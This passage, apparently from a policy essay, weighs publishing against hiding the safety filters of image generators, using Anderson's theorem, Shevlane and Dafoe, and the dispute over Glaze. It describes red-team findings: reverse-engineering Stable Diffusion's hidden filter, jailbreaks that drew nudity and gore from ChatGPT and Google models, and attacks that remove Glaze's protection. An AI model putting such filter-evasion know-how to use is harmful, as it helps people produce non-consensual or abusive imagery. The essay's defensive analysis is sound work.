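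Documentation makes such tests more useful, because testers can compare what the filter does with what it is meant to do. A gory picture that gets through is a fault to report if the developer claims to block violence, but if the developer claims to block only nudity, somebody else has to provide a filter for violence.

Publishing safety measures is not enough to get flaws found and fixed. Hall and colleagues point out that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, so a developer who wants outside testing must also permit it. Finding a flaw then helps only if people install the fix. After Laurie's team released its patches for OpenSSL, so many people ignored them that a worm spread through the unpatched machines.

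### 3. Downstream developers need to know what a filter leaves uncovered

Security engineers write down what a system does not protect against as well as what it does. Hall and colleagues call statements of what a system does not protect against negative guarantees, and find that AI researchers have paid them less attention than positive ones. Ideally, they say, a system's specification would include a short section where readers can look up whether the system covers a given threat.

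Suppose a company builds a children's drawing app on an open image model whose "safety filter" checks only for sexual content, as Stable Diffusion's did. Children's prompts produce 10,000 pictures a day, of which 50 are sexual and 100 are violent. Any filter the company can get catches 80 per cent of the pictures it is meant to catch, including 80 per cent of those that another filter missed. These figures are invented, but they show why the company needs to know what the model's filter does not check for.

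| The company's choice | Sexual pictures shown per day | Violent pictures shown per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original filter | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Add a second filter for sexual content | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Add a filter for violence | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A company that assumed the "safety filter" covered both nudity and violence would expect 30 bad pictures a day and get 110. If it knew only that the filter was weak, it might buy a better nudity filter, which would remove 8 of them. With one sentence of documentation on what the filter covers, it would choose the violence filter, which would remove 80.

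The company can't solve the problem by adding every filter on the market. If each one wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the 9,850 harmless pictures, each leaves about 98 children a day without the picture they asked for.

A sceptic could reply that a responsible company would test the filter itself, and that the documentation may be wrong or out of date. This is partly right, because nobody should use an untested filter in a product for children, and reading a description of a filter can't replace measuring its error rate on the company's own pictures.

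But a company that doesn't know what a filter is for has to guess what to test. Small companies may not have the resources to test many guesses, and the start-up in samulik's thread didn't. Testing also can't show whether a gap is deliberate or whether the next version will close it.

CSAM filters are especially hard for an ordinary company to check, because it can't legally test them by trying to produce the material. It has to depend on what the model's developer and specialist organisations report.

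*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, warns that documentation that helps well-meaning people find well-protected models also helps offenders find vulnerable ones. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing the details privately with downstream companies, but developers of open models often don't know who those companies are.

### 4. Secrecy can hide censorship, bias and neglect

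A filter limits what millions of people can make pictures of. If its rules are secret, the public can't tell whether it blocks only pornography or also, say, cartoons of a president. Rando and colleagues raise this concern about closed services as well as open models. They cite a post by Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, for the concern that OpenAI might be concealing censorship by not disclosing which concepts DALL·E blocks. Stability AI's own product had a hidden list of blocked concepts.

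Users can often find bias by experiment, but they can't easily tell from the outside whether anyone intended it. Only the recovered list settled that question for the blocked pictures of Donald Trump. The list also revealed the neglect of violence.

Hall and colleagues think such control matters most where people can't judge a technology for themselves or avoid using it. Engineers and regulators, for example, inspect bridges on behalf of the people who cross them. Hall and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to open AI systems to similar inspection, because the harms are often hard to see and customers rarely demand it.

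However, publication doesn't guarantee control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports openness about AI risks but acknowledges that transparency alone doesn't repair harm or ensure that anyone is held accountable for it. Companies also choose what to reveal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish information about the safeguards on its riskier models, but the promise lets OpenAI redact or summarise that information to protect safety or intellectual property. Both reasons can be legitimate, but readers of a redacted report can't check which one applied.

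Hall and colleagues raise another difficulty, for which they know of no good parallel in computer security. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a service announced that it blocks any picture with a similarity above 0.19 to "nude". Some users would aim for 0.189, and the similarity score would become a worse guide to which pictures are explicit. Hall and colleagues still see important benefits in publishing such measures, because nobody can fully understand a system, or its biases, without knowing them.

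To judge a filter for censorship and bias, the public needs to know which subjects it blocks, who chose them and how often it wrongly blocks pictures of different groups of people, but not the exact threshold. This information would be of little use to someone trying to get a picture past the filter. Publishing it wouldn't force a developer to change anything, but journalists, courts and legislators have difficulty challenging a rule they don't know exists.

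### 5. Developers who expect scrutiny take more care

Hoepman and Jacobs argue that programmers write cleaner code and check it more thoroughly if they know others will read it, because they lose respect and credibility for sloppy work. This benefit could arise even if outsiders never found a flaw, because the developer would have removed some flaws before publication.

Hoepman and Jacobs distinguish security, exposure and risk. Security depends on how many vulnerabilities a system has and how serious they are. Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, and risk combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do. Publishing an existing system's code adds no new flaws, so its security is unchanged at first, but its exposure rises because the existing flaws become easier to find. They expect security to improve later, as people fix the flaws and developers become more careful.

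Hoepman and Jacobs cite two leaks to show that secrets are hard to keep and that closed code can be very bad. When code for Diebold's voting machines appeared on the internet, researchers found terrible programming errors in it. When parts of Microsoft's Windows NT code leaked, somebody published the first attack based on it within days. But the Windows leak also shows how quickly attackers can use what they learn.

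For image models, much depends on how long the period of greater exposure lasts. Hoepman and Jacobs expect it to be short, because users of open software can install fixes quickly. They limit their argument to ordinary computers and say that other considerations may apply to devices whose software is hard to update. Open image models run on ordinary computers but are similarly hard to update, because old copies stay in circulation and the people most likely to misuse them have no reason to install fixes.

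Publishing safety measures might make developers more careful before release, and this benefit wouldn't depend on updates. *Position* describes documenting child safety measures as a natural point for developers to pause and assess their safeguards. It also cites research in which filling out model cards prompted developers to think more about ethics. But the paper notes that a developer can still release a model without safeguards against CSAM, even if the model card discloses their absence.

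Laurie's experience with OpenSSL casts doubt on this premise. Its programmers knew that anyone could read their code, and the code was still messy. The code for Stable Diffusion's filter was also public from the start, yet the filter's model card still had blank fields years later. Publication puts little pressure on developers if nobody reads what they publish.

A developer can make scrutiny more certain by hiring outside experts and committing in advance to publish their report, a practice that Hall and colleagues describe in the software industry. This seems more likely to change behaviour than the possibility that a stranger will read the code. The premise that scrutiny makes developers more careful is plausible, but it has the least evidence behind it. Hoepman and Jacobs support it with reasoning and examples, but do not measure how much care developers take with and without an audience.

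### Which premises need the weights

Most of the argument concerns only documentation. The maker of a children's app needs the same facts about a filter whether it downloads a model or pays for access to a closed one. A company with a closed model can tell the public which subjects its filter blocks and how often the filter makes mistakes, without releasing any weights. It can also publish an outside review, which opens its staff's work to criticism.

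To search for flaws, however, outsiders need something to test. They can send prompts to a closed service, but its operator can limit how many they send or block them entirely. To find out why a filter fails, they usually need its code and weights, but not necessarily the generator's. Rando and colleagues recovered the hidden words using only the filter's files and CLIP, so a developer could open a filter to inspection while keeping the generator closed. Attackers could then also practise on a copy of the filter.

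Researchers need the generator's weights to answer other questions, such as how easily fine-tuning undoes its safety training, unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Some checks, such as the audit of LAION-5B (a public collection of links to images), require the training data instead.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to both open and closed models, but it is much harder to satisfy once the weights are public, because the developer gives up the measures a closed operator can use in place of a key.

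## The argument for keeping safety measures secret

Unlike an encryption system, a content filter has no secret key. Its design is the only thing the developer can hide, so the developer may as well hide it. This is the best starting point for the case against publishing the filter.

Supporters of secrecy can argue that it helps even if the secret eventually gets out, as long as it deters some attackers and delays others. How much it helps depends on who the attackers are and what they would know anyway.

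Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to work this out. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the largest versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from computer security: attackers could build such a model themselves, defenders needed to study it, and obscurity doesn't provide security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments applied to AI research.

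Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a given piece of knowledge would help attackers or defenders more. How much it helps defenders depends largely on whether a fix exists and can reach the people who need it. Attackers benefit more if they would not have learned it anyway, if they could use it, and if they can turn knowledge of a defence into an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe were considering published research, but their questions apply to a safety filter with little change.

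### What attackers gain from publication

Publishing a safety measure does little to help attackers if they would learn how it works anyway. They may work it out themselves, as Rando and colleagues did with the hidden words in Stable Diffusion's safety filter, although a classifier on a private server is harder to reconstruct.

Attackers may also learn from each other, which is a serious problem for secrecy. One capable person who finds a gap can post it on a forum for every reader to use. On this reasoning, secrecy has to work against the most capable attacker who is willing to share what they find.

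Shevlane and Dafoe give a partial reply in discussing the GPT-2 debate, where one question was whether states that run disinformation campaigns could do the research themselves. They say this is possible, but that one should consider all wrongdoers, not only the most capable, since many have much less talent and computing power.

Many people who make sexual deepfakes seem to be casual users. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) describes a study of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, which Google released in July. Of those who admitted making nude images with AI, 20 per cent said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. The study concluded that compulsory safety measures could deter some of this abuse.

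Some people give up after two refusals. This is a good argument for having a filter but a weaker one for hiding how it works, because these people would give up whether or not the design was public. Secrecy only affects people who would have looked up the design and used it.

Researchers sometimes excuse publishing by saying that a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this excuse when weighing whether to publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

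Attackers also have to be able to use what they learn. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without money, equipment or further knowledge. A filter's threshold is closer to the second kind. A user who reads that a closed service blocks pictures above a certain score still has to find a request that produces a forbidden picture scoring below that threshold, and the service doesn't show the scores. A downloadable copy of the filter helps an attacker far more, because it gives the score for any picture.

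Finally, publishing a defence may help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a language model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news, along with a detector for its output. When the team removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. The same reasoning would support Google DeepMind's decision to let only trusted testers use the detector for its SynthID watermark.

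Little of this argument applies to publishing a general description of what a filter covers. People who argue for or against "publishing the safety measures" may mean anything from publishing such a description to releasing the filter's weights.

Shevlane and Dafoe also mention a military comparison from the legal scholar Peter Swire. An army doesn't publish the location of its land mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders about where they are. Filters are a poor match in this respect, because a developer knows its filter's settings but not every picture that will get through, and outsiders have repeatedly found such pictures.

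### The Goldilocks zone

Publication probably helps attackers of middling ability most, because people with very little skill can't use the finding and people with a great deal of skill would have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

The effect of publication on any group of attackers is the number who could use the finding once it was public, minus the number who would have had it and used it without publication. The figures below are invented and concern publishing technical details of a closed service's filter.

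| Group | People who want to get past the filter | Could use the details if published | Would have them anyway | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hobbyists | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Specialists | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Publication adds 61 attackers, and 50 of them are hobbyists. Casual users are ten times as numerous as hobbyists, but few of them can use a technical description, and specialists hardly need one.

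The result depends heavily on the form of publication. Suppose someone turned the details into a program that anyone could run, so that 500 of the casual users and all of the hobbyists could use them. The additions would rise to 500, 90 and 1, or 591 in all. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for people who attack computers with tools they don't understand. The "Einstein case" is the opposite extreme, a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could make. The zone then extends to very capable attackers, because even they would not have made the discovery alone.

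Sharing among attackers has the opposite effect. If the specialists posted their findings where most hobbyists would see them, 50 of the 60 hobbyists who could use the details might already have them. If the developer then published the details, that would add 10 hobbyists instead of 50, and 21 people in total.

Different parts of a publication can help different people. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a scientific insight mainly helps skilled people who couldn't quite have reached it themselves, code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. A developer can use these differences to decide what to leave out. A description of what a filter covers, without code or settings, helps the hobbyists in the table very little.

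Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This doesn't settle the matter for filters, because their conclusion relies heavily on attacks that exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Those habits are hard to change, whereas a filter on a company's server is software that the company can change.

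### Whom a secret can stop

The table assumes that the filter stands between the attacker and the picture. This isn't true of everyone who uses an image generator.

Keeping the workings of an open model's filter secret offers no protection, because anyone who runs the model at home can leave the filter out. Secrecy about the other measures helps little more. If a developer has removed nudity from the training data or fine-tuned the model against it, a person with the weights can try to train it back in without knowing the developer's method. A detailed account might save them some experiments, but they can judge their progress by looking at the images the model produces.

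People who share a generated picture may still be caught by the platform's own classifiers. OpenAI publishes a model card for its CSAM classifier but gives only vetted organisations access to it, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about detectors quite well. Keeping the working detector away from offenders may slow the spread of a picture, though it can't prevent someone from making it. But the Google study found that much non-consensual sexual imagery made with AI is sent by direct message or kept in private cloud storage, where it is less likely to be detected.

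A user of a hosted service, by contrast, can't switch the filter off, because the host runs both the open model and the filter. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an early case. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, had an image generator that relied on the computing company OctoML. After OctoML added a filter, 404 Media made a plain request for nudity and got a message that OctoML had blocked the image, with a link for reporting mistakes. Users could tell from the message that OctoML had a filter, and they could learn roughly what it blocked by trying different requests, but they could not inspect it.

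Secrecy can help a service that hosts an open model only if the filter is its own, because users can download a public filter and practise getting past it. Users can also leave, since somebody else may offer the same model without the filter. The filter therefore mostly holds back people who lack the hardware, skill or patience to use the model elsewhere.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether a host benefits from using settings that an attacker hasn't practised on. The study imitated a hosted service by combining an open FLUX.2 model with OpenAI's moderation software, then varied only how readily the software blocked finished pictures. Two older automated attack programs got 8.3 and 13.0 per cent of their pictures past a lenient setting, but none past a strict setting that they had not trained on.

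The programs also got nothing through when they trained against the strict setting itself. The host's gain therefore seems to have come from strictness rather than surprise, so this result supports hiding the settings less than it first appears to.

Hiding how a safety filter works is most likely to be worthwhile for a developer of image models when the model is closed. The operator keeps both the generator and the filter private and can change the filter without telling anyone. A user who gives up on the service has to move to another closed model or to an open one that makes less convincing pictures.

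### How long a closed model's secrets last

Closed developers disclose some of their safety measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes text classifiers that can stop a request before generation begins, image classifiers for pictures that users upload, and a check on the finished image. OpenAI built the protections for Images 2.5 on the same foundations and added safeguards for new risks. The general plan has therefore been public across two versions of the product, but OpenAI has not published the classifiers or the test prompts.

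Kharlapenko and colleagues left Midjourney, another large closed service, out of their tests because it has no public programming interface suitable for controlled comparisons. Such limited access can prevent even well-meaning testers from finding a filter's weaknesses, whether or not the company intended this.

Developers can't keep the structure of a filter secret indefinitely. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) inferred the undisclosed stages of the filters in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 with only the access an ordinary outsider has. A developer who publishes a filter's structure therefore gives specialists little they couldn't already get.

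Knowing how a filter is designed is not enough to get past it reliably. Earlier studies reported very high success rates against DALL·E 3, one as high as 85.71 per cent. But when Kharlapenko and colleagues, who work for the AI security company White Circle, retested several of these methods and compared the results with human judgements, they found that hardly any attempts got through.

Part of the difference comes from how successes were counted. Many researchers had used automatic judges that misclassified harmless pictures as forbidden. In one run, the original judge counted 55 successes from 75 prompts, and a stricter judge counted only 5. The rest of the difference arises because operators often block known tricks, so an attack that worked last year may fail today. This is encouraging for closed services, but it is mainly evidence for keeping a filter up to date, which an operator can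 do just as well after publishing a description of it.

White Circle's own automated method did better, and it used a language model that anyone can download. Infobae reports that Denis Shilov, the company's founder, told Ars Technica that attackers can break the defences of the most advanced models without using such models themselves. If free software can search for gaps, more people will find them without help. That shrinks the Goldilocks zone from above, so hiding the filter's details stops fewer attackers. White Circle sells security services and its own staff judged the pictures, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

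Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to explain failures. In tests reported in October 2026, White Circle's method produced forbidden nudity more often with newer models than with older ones. The rate rose from 3.3 to 7.8 per cent for OpenAI and from 9.5 to 20.7 per cent for Google. The study could not determine why, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. White Circle suspects either that more capable models are better at following unusual instructions or that the companies prioritised capability over protection, but Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* notes that White Circle has no proof of either. The two explanations call for different remedies, and only the companies know what they changed.

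Outsiders can find many gaps without knowing how a filter works. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven image generators with requests for pictures that are not openly shocking but would help someone with a harmful purpose, and the models rarely refused. Nobody had to study a classifier to learn this, and a user with bad intentions would learn it just as quickly.

Mindgard, a British firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found another gap by slightly altering a joke prompt that was already popular online. ChatGPT responded with gory and sexualised pictures, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a June 2026 BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard said further small changes still worked. The BBC did not print the prompt.

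That last decision suggests a distinction that supporters of secrecy could emphasize more. A working prompt is a complete attack that takes no skill to copy, so publishing it helps script kiddies. A description of which subjects a filter covers isn't a complete attack and isn't easy to turn into one. The strong case for withholding the prompt therefore doesn't extend to the description.

### The dispute over Glaze

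Glaze is a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago that alters pictures to make an artist's style harder for AI models to copy. Artists apply it to their own work, usually because a developer or a user has ignored their wishes. Although it is not a model developer's safety measure, it is relevant here because its makers say they keep their code secret for security, and because other researchers then tested how well the protection held.

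Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. People barely notice the changes, but an image model processes the picture as if it were in a different style. In Glaze's own example, the model treats a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting. A model fine-tuned on such pictures should produce images quite unlike the artist's work.

The makers say that they did not publish the code "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", which are attacks designed against a particular defence. They also say that the changes differ from picture to picture and are hard to reverse-engineer. However, an attacker may be able to damage the changes without working out what they are.

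*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Two of the four researchers, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, had helped reverse-engineer Stable Diffusion's filter. The team used the original code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze's makers could not share theirs, so the team ran the released Windows program without seeing its code.

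The team chose ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and protected 18 pictures by each. They then fine-tuned an open model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on the protected pictures and had it draw ten subjects in each artist's style. For comparison, they did the same with unprotected pictures. Five people looked at each pair of results and chose the better one, once for quality and once for style. The score for an artist, on either question, is:

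success rate = (choices for the copy made from protected pictures) / (10 subjects × 5 people)

If 20 of the 50 choices favour the copy made from protected pictures, the score is 40 per cent. A score of 50 per cent means the protection made no visible difference, and a score near zero means it worked very well.

With the most effective of four simple methods for weakening the protection, the median score was above 40 per cent for all three tools. Without any attempt to weaken it, people still preferred the copy made from Glaze-protected pictures about 30 per cent of the time, whereas the evaluation by Glaze's makers had implied 10 per cent at most. Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference to small variations in how they fine-tuned the model, and an artist cannot control which fine-tuning script a copyist uses. The researchers noticed these variations because Glaze's makers had shared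 their script.

Two of the three tools had public code and Glaze did not, yet all three did badly against the same simple methods. Since the tools differ in other ways, this doesn't prove that Glaze's secrecy was useless. The secrecy may have prevented a worse, more specialised attack. But the copyist didn't need a specialised attack, and hiding the code does nothing against a general one.

The study has some weaknesses. The judges were online workers rather than artists, because most artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' limits. The sample of ten artists was small, and the protection worked much better for some than for others.

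In their reply, Glaze's team thanked the researchers for telling them before publication and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1. They argued that it often damages the picture as well, especially faces and textured art, and released version 2.1 with stronger protection. They disagreed mainly with the study's conclusion, which they took to be that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answered that virus scanners and spam filters are useful without being perfect. They wrote that artists are losing work now and understand that they will have to update their tools.

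Hönig and colleagues are more concerned about artists who trust the tool and post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. An update protects only later uploads, because copyists may already have saved the old files. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, gives this as the reason he and his co-authors did not wait for a fix. He gives developers time to repair a flaw when they can fix it for everyone. In this case, a fix could not protect pictures already online, and each day of delay would have let more artists rely on a protection he knew was weak.

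Glaze may well deter a lazy copyist, and its makers acknowledge on their website that it is not a permanent solution and list known attacks. But an artist can't get lasting protection from a secret program, because the secret would have to last for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the picture. The operator of a closed image generator has to keep a secret only until the next change to the filter.

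The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* describes a later attack on Glaze by other researchers. Their method, LightShed, detects the changes made by Glaze and its sister program NightShade, works out their form and removes them. By then people had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times. The LightShed team does not offer its code for download either. Researchers must request it by email and may use it only for research. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this restriction better than Glaze's, because anyone could use a finished removal program, while a copyist with Glaze's code would still have work to do.

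## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing how a safety measure works helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it. A well-known result in computer security is that these two effects cancel out under ideal conditions. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, proved this in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and restated it with a longer list of exceptions in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005). He had ordinary software in mind, and image generators are exceptions in several ways.

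### Anderson's theorem

Testers find the most obvious flaws first. A flaw that causes a failure every ten minutes will probably turn up within the first half hour, while one that causes a failure once a year may stay hidden for a year. If the developer repairs each flaw as it appears, the remaining ones are rarer and the system fails less often. Under the standard assumptions of reliability theory, the failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is about

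K/t

where K depends on how good the system was to begin with. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate. A developer who wants a large system to run for 100,000 hours between failures therefore has to test it for at least about that long, a pattern that a study of IBM's mainframe software found in practice.

The failure rate falls this slowly because of flaws that are neither common nor very rare. If a flaw causes E failures per hour, the chance that testers still haven't found it after t hours is e^(−Et), so on average it adds E × e^(−Et) to the failure rate. After 1,000 hours of testing, testers have almost certainly found a flaw that causes a failure every 100 hours. They almost certainly haven't found one that causes a failure every 100,000 hours, but it adds little to the failure rate. A flaw that causes a failure every 1,000 hours adds about 37 times as much on average as the 100,000-hour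 flaw. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that cause a failure about once in the time already spent testing, and a large system always has more of those.

Suppose the developer hides the design, so that outsiders take λ (lambda) times as long to find any given flaw. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If the developer's staff tested the system for t hours with full access, an attacker without access finds flaws at the rate K/(λt), so secrecy has reduced the failure rate by a factor of λ.

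But if the testers also had to work without the design, their t hours were equivalent to only t/λ hours of testing with full access. Someone with full access would then find flaws at the rate K/(t/λ) = λK/t. The attacker, without that access, is λ times slower and finds them at the rate K/t. The λ cancels because secrecy slowed repairs and attacks by the same factor.

Anderson expects commercial software to end up close to this result. A few dozen staff test a product with access to its code, then perhaps tens of thousands of volunteers try it without the code, and the volunteers' total hours soon far exceed those of the staff. The UK Government's *Open Source Software and Security* (2011) takes much the same view of the software that public bodies buy, stating that open source "as a category, is no more or less secure" than closed software.

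The theorem assumes that a system has many flaws, that they are independent of each other, that testers find them at random, and that the developer fixes each one immediately without bringing back old ones. Anderson doesn't claim that real systems meet these conditions. He compares his result to an economic theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. When European governments auctioned mobile phone frequencies, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. The theorem still helped economists work out where to look for the cause of the difference.

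Anderson's rough check also departs from the ideal. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If every user's hours counted equally as testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Anderson infers that Linux started with better code or had more effective testers. However, the number of reported vulnerabilities is a poor measure of reliability because it also depends on how many people report them.

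### How well a safety filter fits the assumptions

An image filter's failures often share a cause. Stable Diffusion's filter had no concept for violence, so it let through every kind of violent picture. Another ten thousand hours of testing would have turned up more violent pictures but no new flaw.

Anderson gives the example of the processors that protect bank card PINs in cash machines. For about twenty years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. When a protection has related flaws, finding one can quickly lead to others, so a long period without known attacks is poor evidence that the protection is sound. A supporter of secrecy could answer that it worked for the banks for twenty years, far longer than image generators have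 been in public use.

Testing isn't random either. Anderson observes that a developer's paid testers are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break in. In the early 1990s, students in Germany worked hard to break Sky TV's encryption because they could not legally subscribe to the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Similarly, someone determined to make a forbidden picture may find as many flaws in an hour as routine testing finds in many hours.

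Rare flaws also favour the attacker if there are enough of them. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every thousand hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find a flaw. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand of the flaws, or 0.1 per cent, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker uses. Image generators resemble this case because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. Blocking prompts one at a time is nearly hopeless, so developers need repairs that remove whole groups of failures, such as a better classifier.

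Finally, new versions bring new flaws. Anderson expects most failures in growing software to come from newly added code. White Circle found higher rates of forbidden nudity with newer models from OpenAI and Google, which would fit this pattern, but White Circle could not establish the cause.

### How much outside testing publication must attract

Anderson's formulas can still show which assumptions are needed to argue for publication. The following example extends them with invented figures and is not in his papers.

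Suppose K is 1, λ is 4, and the developer's staff have tested a filter for 2,500 hours with full access. If the developer keeps the design secret, attackers find a way past the filter at a rate of 1/(4 × 2,500), or once in 10,000 hours of trying. If the developer publishes the design, secrecy no longer slows attackers, and the rate rises to once in 2,500 hours.

Suppose publication also attracts outsiders who spend 10,000 hours testing the filter and report the flaws they find. Once the developer has fixed these flaws, the filter has had 12,500 hours of testing with full access. Attackers then succeed once in 12,500 hours, so publication helps defenders more than attackers. In general, this happens when the outside testing that publication attracts is more than (λ − 1) times the inside testing. In this example, the threshold is 3 × 2,500, or 7,500 hours.

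Only testing that would not have happened without publication counts towards the 7,500 hours. Suppose outsiders would have spent 10,000 hours on the secret filter anyway, at a quarter of the speed, which is equivalent to 2,500 hours with full access. The secret filter would then fail only once in 20,000 hours, and publication would need to attract more than 17,500 hours in total. The gap matters less as the totals grow. With a million outside hours in both cases, the secret filter fails once in 1,010,000 hours and the published one once in 1,002,500, which is practically the equality that Anderson predicted.

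The example also assumes that publication removes all of the attackers' difficulty. A general description of what a filter covers removes much less. If it reduced λ only from 4 to 3.8, attackers would succeed once every 9,500 hours instead of every 10,000, and 500 extra hours of outside testing would make up the difference. So a developer who doubts that volunteers will contribute thousands of hours of testing could still publish a general description at very little risk.

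### When fixes reach only some copies

A repair protects only the copies that receive it. Let p be the share of copies that get the fixes in the example, which then fail once in 12,500 hours. The rest still fail once in 2,500 hours, because attackers know the design and nobody has repaired them. The average failure rate is:

p/12,500 + (1 − p)/2,500

| Share of copies that get the fixes | Average failures per 10,000 hours of attack |
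|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 |
| 75% | 1.60 |
| 90% | 1.12 |
| 93.75% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

A secret design fails once per 10,000 hours, so secrecy is safer even if 90 per cent of the copies get the fixes. The two options are equally safe at 93.75 per cent. More testing can lower this figure, but even if outsiders found every flaw and repaired copies never failed, publication would be safer only if less than 1/λ of the copies, a quarter here, went without the fixes.

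The average assumes that attackers pick copies at random, which favors publication. If ten equally large services ran the filter and nine installed the fixes, a sensible attacker would look for the tenth. The example also leaves out that published fixes can show attackers where the flaw was. Anderson cites an argument by security researcher Eric Rescorla that finding and fixing flaws may do more harm than good. If flaws are numerous and unrelated, removing a few hardly strengthens the repaired copies, but copies without the fix become trivial to attack.

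Good data on how disclosure affects attacks are scarce. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) mentions one major exception, a study in which the number of attacks on a disclosed flaw grew roughly with the square root of time, so the total would about double when the time since disclosure quadrupled. A later comparison of software flaws, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more targets after full public disclosure than after limited disclosure. Both studies concern specific flaws, which give attackers more to work with than general accounts of a protection do.

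Slow repair has the same effect as incomplete repair. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix a mainframe bug the eighth time somebody reported it, and customers put off installing updates that might stop an important system from working. Suppose a closed service publishes its filter's design, outsiders do all their testing in the first month, and the operator installs the fixes at the end of that month. The service is worse off than under secrecy for the first month and slightly better off afterwards. With the figures above, publication takes sixteen months to break even, because the fixes have then been in place for fifteen sixteenths of the time, or 93.75 per cent. OpenAI released an image model in April 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, so an operator on that schedule would gain only if the fixes carried over to later versions.

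Slow repair is more dangerous when attackers can find flaws faster. The blog Schneier on Security, writing about Anthropic's Mythos model, judges that AI currently makes software flaws easier to find and exploit than to find and fix, but it expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. The operator of a closed image generator might well benefit from better repair tools, but those tools can't help a released copy that nobody updates.

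### Models that nobody can recall

A p of 93.75 per cent is hard to reach because old copies of a downloaded model stay in use. The developer has no list of the copies, and companies that built products on them may not hear of a fix or may not want to disturb a working product.

The owner of a copy of ordinary software usually wants it to be secure. A bank, for example, installs updates to protect its own money. But the owner of a copy of an image generator may be the attacker, and the victim may be a woman whose photograph the owner has uploaded. Even if 95 per cent of copies had a fix installed, it would prevent very little non-consensual intimate imagery if nearly everyone who wanted to make it used the other 5 per cent.

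The calculation works best for downloaded models inside a product, such as a drawing app whose users can't alter the filter. The app's company wants the fix, and some users may be trying to get forbidden pictures. Here it makes sense to ask how many hours an attacker needs and how many apps are up to date.

Anderson's model does not apply to a filter that the attacker can remove. The model assumes that an attacker has to search for a flaw and that repairs make the search longer. Someone who can delete the filter does not need to find a flaw, so neither λ nor the hours of testing make any difference.

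Safety training inside the weights is a harder case. Fine-tuning can undo it, and fine-tuning is a known procedure rather than a rare flaw that testers might find and repair. The useful figure for this measure is how much data, computing time and skill it takes to undo. Publishing a method that reduces those requirements would help attackers, and no later fix could reach the models they already have.

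### How often an attacker can try

Peter Swire, the legal scholar who made the comparison with land mines, argues that the value of secrecy depends on how often an attacker can try. A 2001 draft of his theory, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, describes a pit that a homeowner has dug in a path and covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but others who see it happen or hear about it will walk round the pit. The homeowner can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times. A hidden camera can stay secret for much longer, because a trespasser may come and go without noticing it.

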